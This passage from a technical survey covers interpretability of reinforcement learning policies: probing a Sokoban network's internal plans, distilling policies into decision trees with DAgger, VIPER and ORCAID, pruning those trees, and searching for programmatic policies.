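Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans inside the network. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe received only the network's 32 activations at that square and had 160 parameters, far too few to solve the puzzle. These probes were much more accurate than probes given the raw observation. Adding the activations at neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network evidently stores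 its predictions about a square at that square.

Together, the probes' outputs form a map of arrows that usually links boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend several of these routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first extended a route that turned out to be blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the decoded plan became steadily more accurate.

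Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each possible answer, and adding this list to the activity at a square pushes the network towards that answer. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

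| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes of about the same size succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because disrupting the short route is sometimes enough. The trained probes still did much better at every layer, which is good evidence that the decoded plan affects behaviour.

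### A harder test, and a reason for pacing

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. They made the smallest change to the activity that raised the desired direction's score to a set level, and reduced the scores of the other answers to zero. The table shows how well each probe predicted the future and how often an intervention changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

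| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case figures count a success if at least one of the alternatives worked. They are useful for boxes because the network tended not to follow changes that would have pushed a box into a dead end. Relying on prediction alone can be misleading, since the probe for the next box predicted better than the agent-direction probe but had even less effect.

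The 7.1% for the agent's direction is far below Bush and colleagues' 90% to 99%, but the two tests were different. Bush and colleagues edited many squares in levels that offered a complete alternative route, and repeated the edits as the agent moved. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square in question, which left contradictory information elsewhere in the network. The result of an intervention depends both on whether the network uses a quantity and on how well the experimenter has changed it.

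The same study explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles occur at the start of a level, and the decoded plan improves faster during them than at comparable times. Its F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step during the circles, against 0.60 otherwise. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network six steps of waiting time at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They conclude that most of the circling gives the network time to plan. A simplified rule that removed these moves as unnecessary would also remove the time the original policy uses to find a solution.

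### Reading the plan without a probe

In a follow-up, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that many individual channels could be read without a probe. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box will be pushed right from that square. They inspected all 96 channels and sorted them by hand:

| What the channel represents | Channels |
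|---|---|
| Future path of a box | 20 |
| Future path of the agent | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions combined | 29 |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next move, across the whole grid | 4 |
| Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

The first three groups contain 59 channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels. Erasing the state these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

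Changing the values in the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best-case figure for the earlier box probe. Changing the agent channels redirected it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the corresponding probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that the earlier probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

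Because the channels have meanings, the weights between them become readable too. Some consecutive layers also have no ReLU or other non-linear step between them, so their weights can be multiplied together into a single filter, much as algebra combines terms in an evolved program. Taufeeque and colleagues used these weights to work out how the network builds a plan:

1. Filters that read the board activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
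2. Other filters extend each path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Extending a path straight ahead has a larger weight than turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles create negative values, which stop a path from growing through them.
4. The same extension filters spread these negative values back along the path. This erases the end of a blocked route and lets an alternative grow.
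5. If paths in different directions compete for a square, their channels suppress each other until the strongest wins.
6. The agent channels copy the winning box path and add a path to the box. The last channels pick out the direction at the agent's own square, which becomes the next move.

Separate long-term channels store pushes that are more than about ten steps away. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is finished, so the two don't suppress each other.

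Taufeeque and colleagues tested the fourth step by making the negative values positive. If negative values erase blocked routes, this change should let the neighbouring part of the route survive. It did in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

### Does the explanation predict anything new?

The account also predicts how the network should behave in unfamiliar situations. It should choose whichever route connects first, which is usually the shortest because short routes need fewer extensions. To distinguish this rule from "take the shortest route", Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly completed plans, one for a 13-square route and one for a 7-square route. When both plans were two squares from completion, the network chose the longer route. When the longer one had three squares to go and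 the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

The mechanism also explained why the network failed on large boards. The original output stage, with roughly 800,000 parameters, works only on the training size, so the 2024 study had replaced it with a much smaller readout that chose the same action as the original 77.9% of the time. With this readout, the network could solve zigzag mazes up to 15×15 but not larger ones. The 2025 study found that the path values faded as routes grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain these values by 1.2 allowed the network to solve zigzags up to 25×25, but larger factors could make the activity chaotic.

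### What remains unexplained

The description covers the main way the network builds and revises routes, but it has no fidelity score because it isn't a program that could replace the network. Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes change the network's plan. The team found the same kinds of channels and filters in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, which suggests that the main mechanism is not specific to one training run. All five networks had the same architecture, though.

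The network clearly forms and revises plans, but whether this counts as search is also debatable and depends mostly on the definition. Bush and colleagues compare its method to searching from both ends of a route at once. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. It tentatively concluded that the network doesn't do this, because a probe for the value of a plan had failed. The 2025 study found competing routes and a way of choosing between them, but the test with the 13-square path shows that the winning values don't measure a route's total reward.

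More recently, Anokhin and colleagues applied the probes to two new Sokoban networks with memory, one with two layers and one with four. The four-layer network began with a more complete plan, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and they performed almost equally well. This fits the idea that memory lets a network spread its planning over several steps.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI agents Bush and colleagues' research question and a trained network, but not their paper or internet access. Du and Chung divided the paper into 11 findings, and the agents' reports recovered 8.33 of them on average. The agents were better at finding suitable probes than at using them to change the network's behaviour, and they missed that the network plans from both ends. Bush and colleagues' paper was public before the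 experiment, so it may have been in the language models' training data.

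## Copying a trained policy into a decision tree and pruning it

Distillation trains a simpler policy to imitate a network's choices, without needing any knowledge of what happens inside the network. The simpler policy can then do the task in the network's place, whereas the account of the Sokoban network only explains how it plans. The simpler policy is usually a decision tree. Saulières lists 17 works that copy a policy into a tree and nine that use a graph, the next most common form.

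### From recorded actions to a tree

Suppose a trained network controls the forager. Copying it into a tree takes three steps:

1. Run the network for many episodes. At every time step, record the energy e, the distance d and the action.
2. Put all the records in one group. Try every possible test on a single variable, such as "is d less than 8?", and choose the one that best separates MOVE from REST.
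3. Split the group with this test and repeat step 2 in each part. Stop when a group contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit. Each final group becomes a leaf that gives its most common action.

CART, the standard algorithm for this, usually measures separation by Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the actions. A group of 60 MOVEs and 40 RESTs has an impurity of 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. Suppose a test splits it into one group with 50 MOVEs and 10 RESTs and another with 10 MOVEs and 30 RESTs. The average impurity, weighted by group size, then falls to about 0.32. CART picks the test that reduces this average the most. It never revises an earlier test, so the tree may be larger than necessary. Because each test uses only one variable, the tree also needs many leaves to approximate a sloping boundary such as d = 2e.

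Ringer and Tokic copied ten trained policies in this way, limiting each tree to 1,024 leaves. The tree for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, matched its network's return of 355, and the tree for cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, reached 488 against its network's 500. The trees for two running and walking robots did much worse, reaching 5,023 against 8,898 for the half-cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 for Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few for these tasks. Small errors that build up over an episode may also be a cause.

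### Why small errors compound

If disagreements were independent, a tree that disagrees with the network on only 1% of steps would still have just a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of getting through a 200-step episode without one. In practice, disagreements cluster in difficult situations, so some episodes contain none and others contain many.

A single disagreement between the tree and the network is often harmless, but it can take the agent into situations the network never encountered. Suppose the network always feeds the forager before its energy falls below 6, so the training data contain no lower values. If the tree rests once too often and the energy falls to 4, it will apply a leaf that was fitted only to higher energies. Further mistakes then become more likely, and each one can take the forager further from the situations in the training data.

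Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1 point. If the copy disagrees with the original on a share ε of the situations the original visits, then

extra cost of the copy ≤ T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil every step after it. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 40 points. With ε = 0.01 it is 400, which guarantees nothing because a policy can lose at most 200 points per episode. On most tasks the loss is smaller than the bound, but the bound can't be improved in general because in some problems the loss does grow with the square of T.

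### Asking the network about the copy's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects training data from the situations the copy reaches:

1. Run the network, record its situations and actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Run the copy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Look up what the network would have done in each of them.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new copy.
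5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the copy that does best in validation.

When the tree lets the forager's energy fall to 4, the next round of data includes the action the network would take in that situation. DAgger therefore needs a network that can be run on any situation, and a simulator or real environment in which the tree can make mistakes.

The bound for DAgger is

extra cost of the copy ≤ uTε + a constant

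Here ε is the disagreement that remains in the situations the copies visit, and u is the most points that one wrong action can lose if the network takes over immediately afterwards. If the network can recover from any mistake with a loss of at most 5 points, then with T = 200 and ε = 0.001 the first term is only 1 point. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

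Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier methods. The proof of its formal guarantee assumes a type of learning algorithm that does not exist for decision trees, because small changes to a tree do not change its error smoothly. DAgger is still a sensible procedure for trees, but the guarantee does not apply to them.

### VIPER

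DAgger treats all disagreements alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that this made its trees much larger than necessary, since it spends leaves on situations where the choice hardly matters. Their method, VIPER, gives each situation a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

V(s) is the expected return from following the network from state s onwards. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the network, and the minimum is over all actions. The weight is therefore the largest drop in expected return that one wrong action could cause.

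Suppose the forager has plenty of energy, and moving is worth 10 points and resting 9.9. The weight is 0.1. When the forager is about to starve with food in reach, moving may still be worth 10 points but resting is worth 0, so the weight is 10. VIPER will pick the second situation as training data 100 times as often as the first. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Run the current policy for M episodes and record the states. The current policy is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
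2. Label each state with the network's action and add the pairs to the dataset.
3. Draw a new training set from the dataset, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to the new training set with CART.
5. After N rounds, test all N trees and return the best one.

The weights are based on the copy's loss in each state, which is V(s) minus the value of the action it chose. Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these losses over the states the copy visits exactly equals the difference in return between the network and the copy. VIPER simplifies this by treating every disagreement as if the tree had chosen the worst action, which overstates the loss when the tree's action is only slightly inferior. If a network gives only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithms of these probabilities as values, so the weights reflect how strongly the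 probabilities favor the network's choice rather than a measured loss of return.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to illustrate the difference between agreement and return. An agent starts in the middle and has 30 steps. A side exit near the left end is worth 30 points, and the right end is worth 29.5, so the best policy is to walk left and take the exit. A copy that always walks left differs from this policy in one place but misses the exit and earns nothing, while a copy that always walks right differs almost everywhere and earns 29.5. VIPER's measure of loss favours the second copy, which is the better controller, but anyone who read that copy as a description of the original policy would wrongly conclude that the original walks right.

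| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three returns are the highest possible. The cart-pole tree has one test and two actions. In Atari Pong, VIPER used 80 rounds of 10 episodes each and produced far smaller trees than DAgger. A tree that scored 20 points needed 127 nodes with VIPER and 3,459 with DAgger, and a tree with a perfect score needed 769 with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger.

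Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them. For the simplified Pong game, they used a logic solver to check whether the 31-node tree could ever miss the ball. The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, and test episodes had not revealed the problem because the tree's average score was perfect. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed it, and the solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

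### How later work compares

VIPER (2018) remains a common point of comparison, but later studies have found several weaknesses. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, are not the best available for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if no tree of a reasonable size can approximate the network well, a tree copied from it will perform poorly, even though a different tree might do the task well. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together.

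Continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a motor force, are harder to copy into a tree. Each leaf in an ordinary tree gives a single fixed value, so the tree needs many leaves to approximate a smoothly changing force. This helps to explain the 9,757 nodes for half-cheetah. VIPER's weights also require the value of the worst action, which is harder to find when there are infinitely many actions.

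### Oblique rules for continuous actions

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, address both problems. Their trees use oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of variables, and each leaf contains a formula for the action instead of a fixed value. The method works in four stages:

1. Run the network, group similar states into clusters, and draw new states by adding small random changes to the cluster centres. This stops the most frequently visited states from dominating the data. The network supplies the action for every new state.
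2. Build the tree. For each split, generate many random oblique tests, keep the one that allows the best linear formulas on its two sides, and improve it with a numerical search if the error is still too large. Then drop variables from the formulas if they make little difference.
3. Merge neighbouring regions if one formula fits both almost as well as two did, and simplify the conditions that define them.
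4. Run the result, collect the states in which it differs clearly from the network, and repeat, as in DAgger.

In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. ORCAID reduced one network for this task to two rules that performed as well as the network. Each rule is a linear formula for the acceleration.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary trees, which they also trained in a DAgger loop, and with Cubist, an older method whose rules test single variables and end in linear formulas. The table shows each copy's return as a share of the network's, with the copy's size in brackets. All figures are averages over nine runs.

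| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 93% (1,625) | 95% (250) |
| Lunar Lander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) |
| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) |
| Half-cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) |

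ORCAID's copies were the smallest in every row and usually performed about as well as the best alternative. The ordinary trees are a version of VIPER without its weights, so their failures on the harder tasks do not show how well full VIPER would have done.

The size measure also makes the trees look worse than they are. For ORCAID, it counts the numbers in the tests and formulas, plus the conditions that define the regions. For an ordinary tree, it counts every leaf's path separately, so a test near the top counts once for each leaf below it. In Mountain Car, a tree with one test and two leaves gets a size of 6. Even with a fairer count, the Pendulum tree would have well over 100 leaves, while one of ORCAID's Pendulum models has three tests and four formulas.

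Two copies of a policy can also have the same average error on individual actions but earn very different returns. On the inverted double pendulum, a pole with a joint in the middle, ORCAID and Cubist imitated the network's actions with the same average error, but ORCAID earned 103% of the network's return and Cubist earned 69%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute such gaps to small deviations that build up during an episode.

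Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to find weaknesses in the original networks. They mirrored rules, for example by turning a response to leaning left into a response to leaning right, and let the mirrored rules override the network. These changes would not have improved a network that had learned the task perfectly, but in Swimmer 61% of them raised the return, by up to 4.2%.

### Learning from stored experience

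DAgger, VIPER and ORCAID all query the original policy in new situations, which is impossible if only a log of its past behaviour is available. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents EXPLAIN, a method that works with previously collected episodes. For each situation, the log must contain the chosen action and the original policy's value estimates for all available actions.

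EXPLAIN uses the advantage of an action, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse the action is than following the original policy. The method rests on a lower bound for the copy's performance:

return of the copy − return of the original ≥ A − γD² ÷ (2(1−γ)³)

A is the average advantage of the copy's choices in the situations the original visits. It is usually negative, because the original is good at the task. In each situation, the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities add up to a total, and D is the largest of these totals. γ is the discount factor. The first term covers the copy's mistakes in situations the original visits, and the second allows for the copy reaching situations the log doesn't cover.

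The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, but the factor in front of D² is 495,000. Suppose that in some situation the original chooses between two actions with equal probability and the copy chooses them with probabilities of 51% and 49%. D is then at least 0.02 and the second term is at least 198, so the bound would still hold if the copy earned no reward. The algorithm replaces the factor with an adjustable weight η and makes small changes to the copy that raise the average advantage while keeping its probabilities close to the original's. The theorem is a reason to pursue both goals, but it does not guarantee how well the finished policy will perform.

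In Dispoto and colleagues' experiments, the copy is a linear policy, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs. They first tested it on a pendulum task with 100 actions, many of which had the same effect. Plain imitation tries to reproduce the exact action, even when another would work equally well. Adding the advantage raised the average return and made the results more consistent across six runs. On a version of Mountain Car with 50 actions, plain imitation was good enough.

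The most readable result came from a simulated trading agent. Its original policy was a large collection of decision trees, and a standard analysis rated most of its inputs as important. The linear copy relied mainly on two of them, the quantity that traders want to buy at the best price and the quantity on offer. It buys if the first is larger and sells if it is smaller, which is a single oblique split. The copy earned a satisfactory profit compared with the original, but the simulation charged no transaction costs, so the rule may not be profitable in a real market. Dispoto and colleagues acknowledge that linear policies may be too simple for more intricate behaviour and suggest decision rules as a next step.

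### Pruning by rerunning the policy

A copied tree usually contains branches that contribute little, partly because CART fills whatever space it gets. Ringer and Tokic's cart-pole tree grew far beyond what the task needs simply because the limit allowed it. They compare three ways of cutting such trees back. Two are standard: limiting the depth, and turning a node into a leaf once nearly all its records have the same action. The third uses the policy's performance:

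1. Run the tree and count how often it reaches each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the pruned tree and measure its average return.
4. If the return is high enough, keep the cut. If not, split the batch in half and try each half separately, so that only the nodes that matter stay.
5. Merge leaves that have become redundant, count the visits again and repeat until no further cut passes.

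Step 4 protects nodes that are rarely visited but essential. The forager may almost never come close to starving, but removing the branch for that situation could end the episode.

Ringer and Tokic describe the check in step 4 as a non-inferiority test. It compares the average return with a minimum that depends on three numbers: the largest loss allowed in one round, an absolute floor, and a ceiling that stops one lucky result from raising the minimum too far. Suppose the original tree earns 200, each round may lose up to 10, and the floor is 160. The first pruned tree must earn at least 190. If it earns 192, the next must earn at least 182. The minimum can keep falling this way until it reaches 160, so small losses over many rounds can add up to 40 points. If the first pruned tree earns 230 instead, the ceiling keeps the next minimum at 190.

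The term "non-inferiority test" comes from medical trials, where it has a stricter meaning. A new treatment passes only if the data rule out, with a stated confidence, that it is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Ringer and Tokic's procedure compares averages and doesn't calculate a confidence level. This matters because returns vary widely between episodes. If the difference in return between two trees has a standard deviation of 100 points and the margin is 10, a test at 95% confidence needs about 270 pairs of episodes to give a harmless cut a 50% chance of passing. Trying many cuts makes the problem worse, because some bad ones will pass by luck.

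Their results for a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls show the variation. The figures after the plus-minus signs give the spread of the returns.

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70% |

The 32-leaf tree earned a much higher return than the 116-leaf tree it was pruned from. Some of the removed branches may have been harmful, and Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can reduce overfitting. Chance may also have contributed. Either way, the smallest tree that passes is not necessarily the best. In most tasks, return fell gradually as the trees shrank, then dropped sharply at a certain size. Pruning based on return generally did better than the two standard methods.

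### Pruning with a known model

If every state, action and probability in a task is known, a program called a model checker can calculate a policy's performance directly, without repeated trials. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to prune trees with a guaranteed limit on the loss in performance. Its policies are calculated rather than trained. The model checker first finds the best possible value from the starting state, such as the highest probability of reaching a goal, and a policy that achieves it. The user then chooses the largest acceptable loss, ε.

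The pruning procedure finds every node whose two branches are both leaves. It separately replaces each of these nodes with a single leaf and calculates the value of the resulting tree. If the best of these trees is within ε of the best possible value, the procedure keeps it and starts again. Otherwise it stops. Each check compares the tree with the best possible value rather than the previous tree, so the total loss never exceeds ε, however many nodes it removes.

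Kinská and colleagues give the example of a robot on a hillside that must reach a location while avoiding obstacles. Each move has a 10% chance of sliding the robot south instead. An exact tree for its policy has 33 nodes. Leaving out situations that never arise or don't matter reduces it to 21 nodes without any loss. If the robot's probability of success may drop by 0.001, five nodes are enough. The robot then goes up to the top edge, right to the far edge, and down. This route is slightly risky because the robot can slide into an obstacle on the way up.

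Their larger examples shrink even more. The "before" column gives the size of the exact tree from an earlier version of the program.

| Task | Nodes before | Nodes after | Loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a hillside | 33 | 5 | 0.001 |
| Two stations sharing a data line | 125 | 5 | 0.000001 |
| Two stations sharing a data line | 125 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Five processes sharing a resource | 171,373 | 1 | none needed |

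Pruning accounts for only part of these reductions. Across 38 test problems, it cut the average tree by 16% to 58%, depending on the settings, or by 50% to 79% counting only the trees it changed. Because each check takes time, Kinská and colleagues pruned only trees with fewer than 50 nodes. Much of the remaining reduction came from leaving out states where the choice of action doesn't affect the value. With an allowed loss of 0.01, 30 of the 38 problems had trees of at most 15 nodes, and 18 had trees with a single node.

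The two pruning methods therefore offer different kinds of assurance. Ringer and Tokic's evidence is statistical and covers only the episodes they ran, but their method works with any simulator, even one whose rules are unknown. Model checking guarantees the result for every possible episode from the starting state, including very rare ones, but only in the model. The guarantee fails if the real robot slides 15% of the time.

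Neither method requires the pruned tree to make the same choices as the original policy, and the two can differ greatly. In the five-process problem, the tree's single node specifies one action, and the program picks another at random when that action is unavailable. This achieves the best possible value because nearly all the choices in the original policy were irrelevant. The tree summarizes what the task requires very well, but it doesn't show what the original policy did in the thousands of situations the tree leaves out.

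### Where trees fail

Decision trees work badly on images because testing one pixel reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows. Bastani and colleagues' Pong network took the screen image as input, but their tree used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which separate software had extracted. The tree therefore copies the network's decisions but does not explain how the network interprets the image. They consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most kinds of verification require a model based on such quantities anyway.

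Tasks with many variables are also difficult. Half-cheetah, the most complex task ORCAID was tested on, has 17 inputs and 6 motors. The rules for it still contained more than 3,000 numbers and conditions, and they lost about a fifth of the return. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues expect that larger tasks will require reducing or selecting the inputs first.

Many trees are too big to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees are explainable only in the sense that someone can always list the tests behind an action. A person could not carry out the calculations unaided. This objection is fair for the 9,757-node tree and, to a lesser degree, the 769-node one. However, software can still check such trees, which was Bastani and colleagues' main purpose.

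Kinská and colleagues note that the complexity of the tests matters as well as their number, which is relevant to oblique splits. One test in an ORCAID model for Pendulum checks whether −0.24y − 0.97v is at most −0.60, where y is a coordinate of the pendulum's tip and v is its speed of rotation, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. With some effort, a reader can work out that this mostly tests whether v is high enough, with a threshold that falls from about 0.62 to 0.37 as y rises from 0 to 1.

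Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate the copies on 15 questions about clarity, on a scale from 1 to 5. In Mountain Car, ORCAID averaged 4.3 and the ordinary tree 2.1. In half-cheetah, the tree scored slightly higher, 3.0 to 2.6, but performed much worse. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have not yet compared these ratings with human judgements, and Ringer and Tokic also leave studies with human readers to future work.

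## Searching for a formula or program that does the policy's job

Researchers can also turn a trained network into a formula or a short program. Some try to match the network's actions, as the tree-copying methods do, so that the program describes the network. Others look for any short policy that earns a high return, using the network only as a guide or not at all. The program they find is a new policy for the same task rather than a description of the network.

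### Matching actions or earning reward

Symbolic regression, the usual way to match actions with a formula, searches for the form and constants that reproduce the network's recorded actions with the smallest error. That error can be a poor guide to performance, as the results of ORCAID and Cubist on the inverted double pendulum showed. Suppose the network balances a pole on a cart and pushes right with a force of 2. A formula that pushes right with a force of 4 and one that doesn't push at all both have an error of 2, but the stronger push may still keep the pole up, while doing nothing lets it fall. A short formula also has few terms, and symbolic regression, like DAgger, may use them to match actions in situations where the choice hardly matters.

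Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, compared regression with a direct search for return. They used Mountain Car, cart-pole and an "industrial benchmark", a simulated plant with delayed effects, random noise and hidden variables. In the plant, the agent adjusts three controls to keep wear and consumption low. The experiment had five steps:

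1. Train networks on recorded data to predict what happens after each action. Together they form a learned model of the environment.
2. Evolve formulas by genetic programming, using the return in the learned model as fitness.
3. Train a neural policy in the same model.
4. Evolve other formulas by symbolic regression, using the error in reproducing the neural policy's actions as fitness.
5. Test all the policies in the original simulation.

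Hein and colleagues measured complexity by adding up node weights. Variables, constants, additions, subtractions and multiplications count 1 each, a division counts 2 and an "if" counts 5. They also calculated the complexity each network would have if written as a tree.

| Task | Network's complexity | Direct search | Symbolic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1,581 | Close to the network from complexity 5 | Slightly worse than direct search |
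| Cart-pole | 2,471 | Better than the network from complexity 11 | Worse at almost every size, and less consistent |
| Industrial benchmark | 43,617 | Better than the network from complexity 11 | Performance collapsed |

In Mountain Car, a formula with a single variable was enough to get the car up the hill. It sets the force equal to the car's velocity, so the car always pushes in the direction it is already moving. Longer formulas got the car to the top in fewer steps.

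Ten separate direct searches on cart-pole produced formulas with the same variables and the same ratios between their coefficients. The formulas often differed only by an overall factor, which would have counted as an error in regression but evidently made little difference to the return. The matching ratios suggest that the task determined them.

Hein and colleagues think the networks performed worse than much simpler formulas because the networks had learned to exploit errors in the learned model. A formula that imitates such a network also reproduces this behavior.

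Regression used populations ten times as large as those in the direct search, so a lack of candidates doesn't explain its failure. However, its data came only from the network's own runs, and a DAgger-style loop might have helped. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against plain imitation on a hard task, but not against imitation in general. The winning formulas also provide no information about the network, because the direct search never used it.

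### A network that guides the search

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two approaches. The experimenter supplies a small programming language and a "sketch", which is a grammar for the policy. An algorithm then searches the programs the sketch allows for the one that earns the most reward.

Their main task was to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS, using 29 sensors to set steering and acceleration. The sketch allowed PID controllers, a standard type in engineering, and "if" statements that switch between them. A PID controller adds up three terms, based on the current distance from a target, the sum of recent distances and the latest change. The search works as follows:

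1. Train a network to drive, and record its sensor readings and actions over one lap.
2. List program templates that fit the sketch, shortest first, and tune their constants to imitate the network.
3. Run the closest imitations on the track and start from the one with the highest reward.
4. Drive a lap with the current program and extend the data as in DAgger.
5. Try programs with a similar structure, tune their constants, and pick the one closest to the network on all the data.
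6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the reward stops improving.

The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. "None" means the search did not find, within 12 hours, a program that could finish the race.

| Policy | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without "if" statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | None |
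| Program found without step 4 | None | None |
| Program found without the sketch | None | None |

The network was useful as a guide, but the program drove differently. Its steering varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.13 on the easier track, compared with 0.60 for the network.

Verma and colleagues print one program for acceleration. It fills three long lines, but both branches of its "if" contain the same formula with a different target, so it reduces to

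acceleration = 3.97(T − r) + 0.01S + 48.79(r′ − r)

Here r is the current engine speed, r′ is the previous reading, and S is the sum over the last five readings of T minus the engine speed. The target T is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line and 0.40 otherwise. Since the position runs from −1 to 1 across the track, the higher target applies only in a strip a thousandth of the track's width, where it adds about 0.16 to the acceleration. The rule is therefore almost a single controller, although it is written as two cases.

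The lap times support this reading on the easier track, where removing all "if" statements added 0.04 seconds. Verma and colleagues' method selects the program with fewer "if" statements when lap times differ by less than a second, so by that standard the version without any is better there. On the harder track, the "if" statements cut the lap time by about six seconds.

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a successor called PROPEL, which also changes the network. PROPEL keeps the network's behavior close enough to what a program can express that the program can imitate it.

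### Do programs cope better with new situations?

Verma and colleagues' programs completed laps on four tracks that were not used in the search, while the networks crashed on all four. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks, halving the reward for speed along the track but keeping the same penalties for straying from the centre line.

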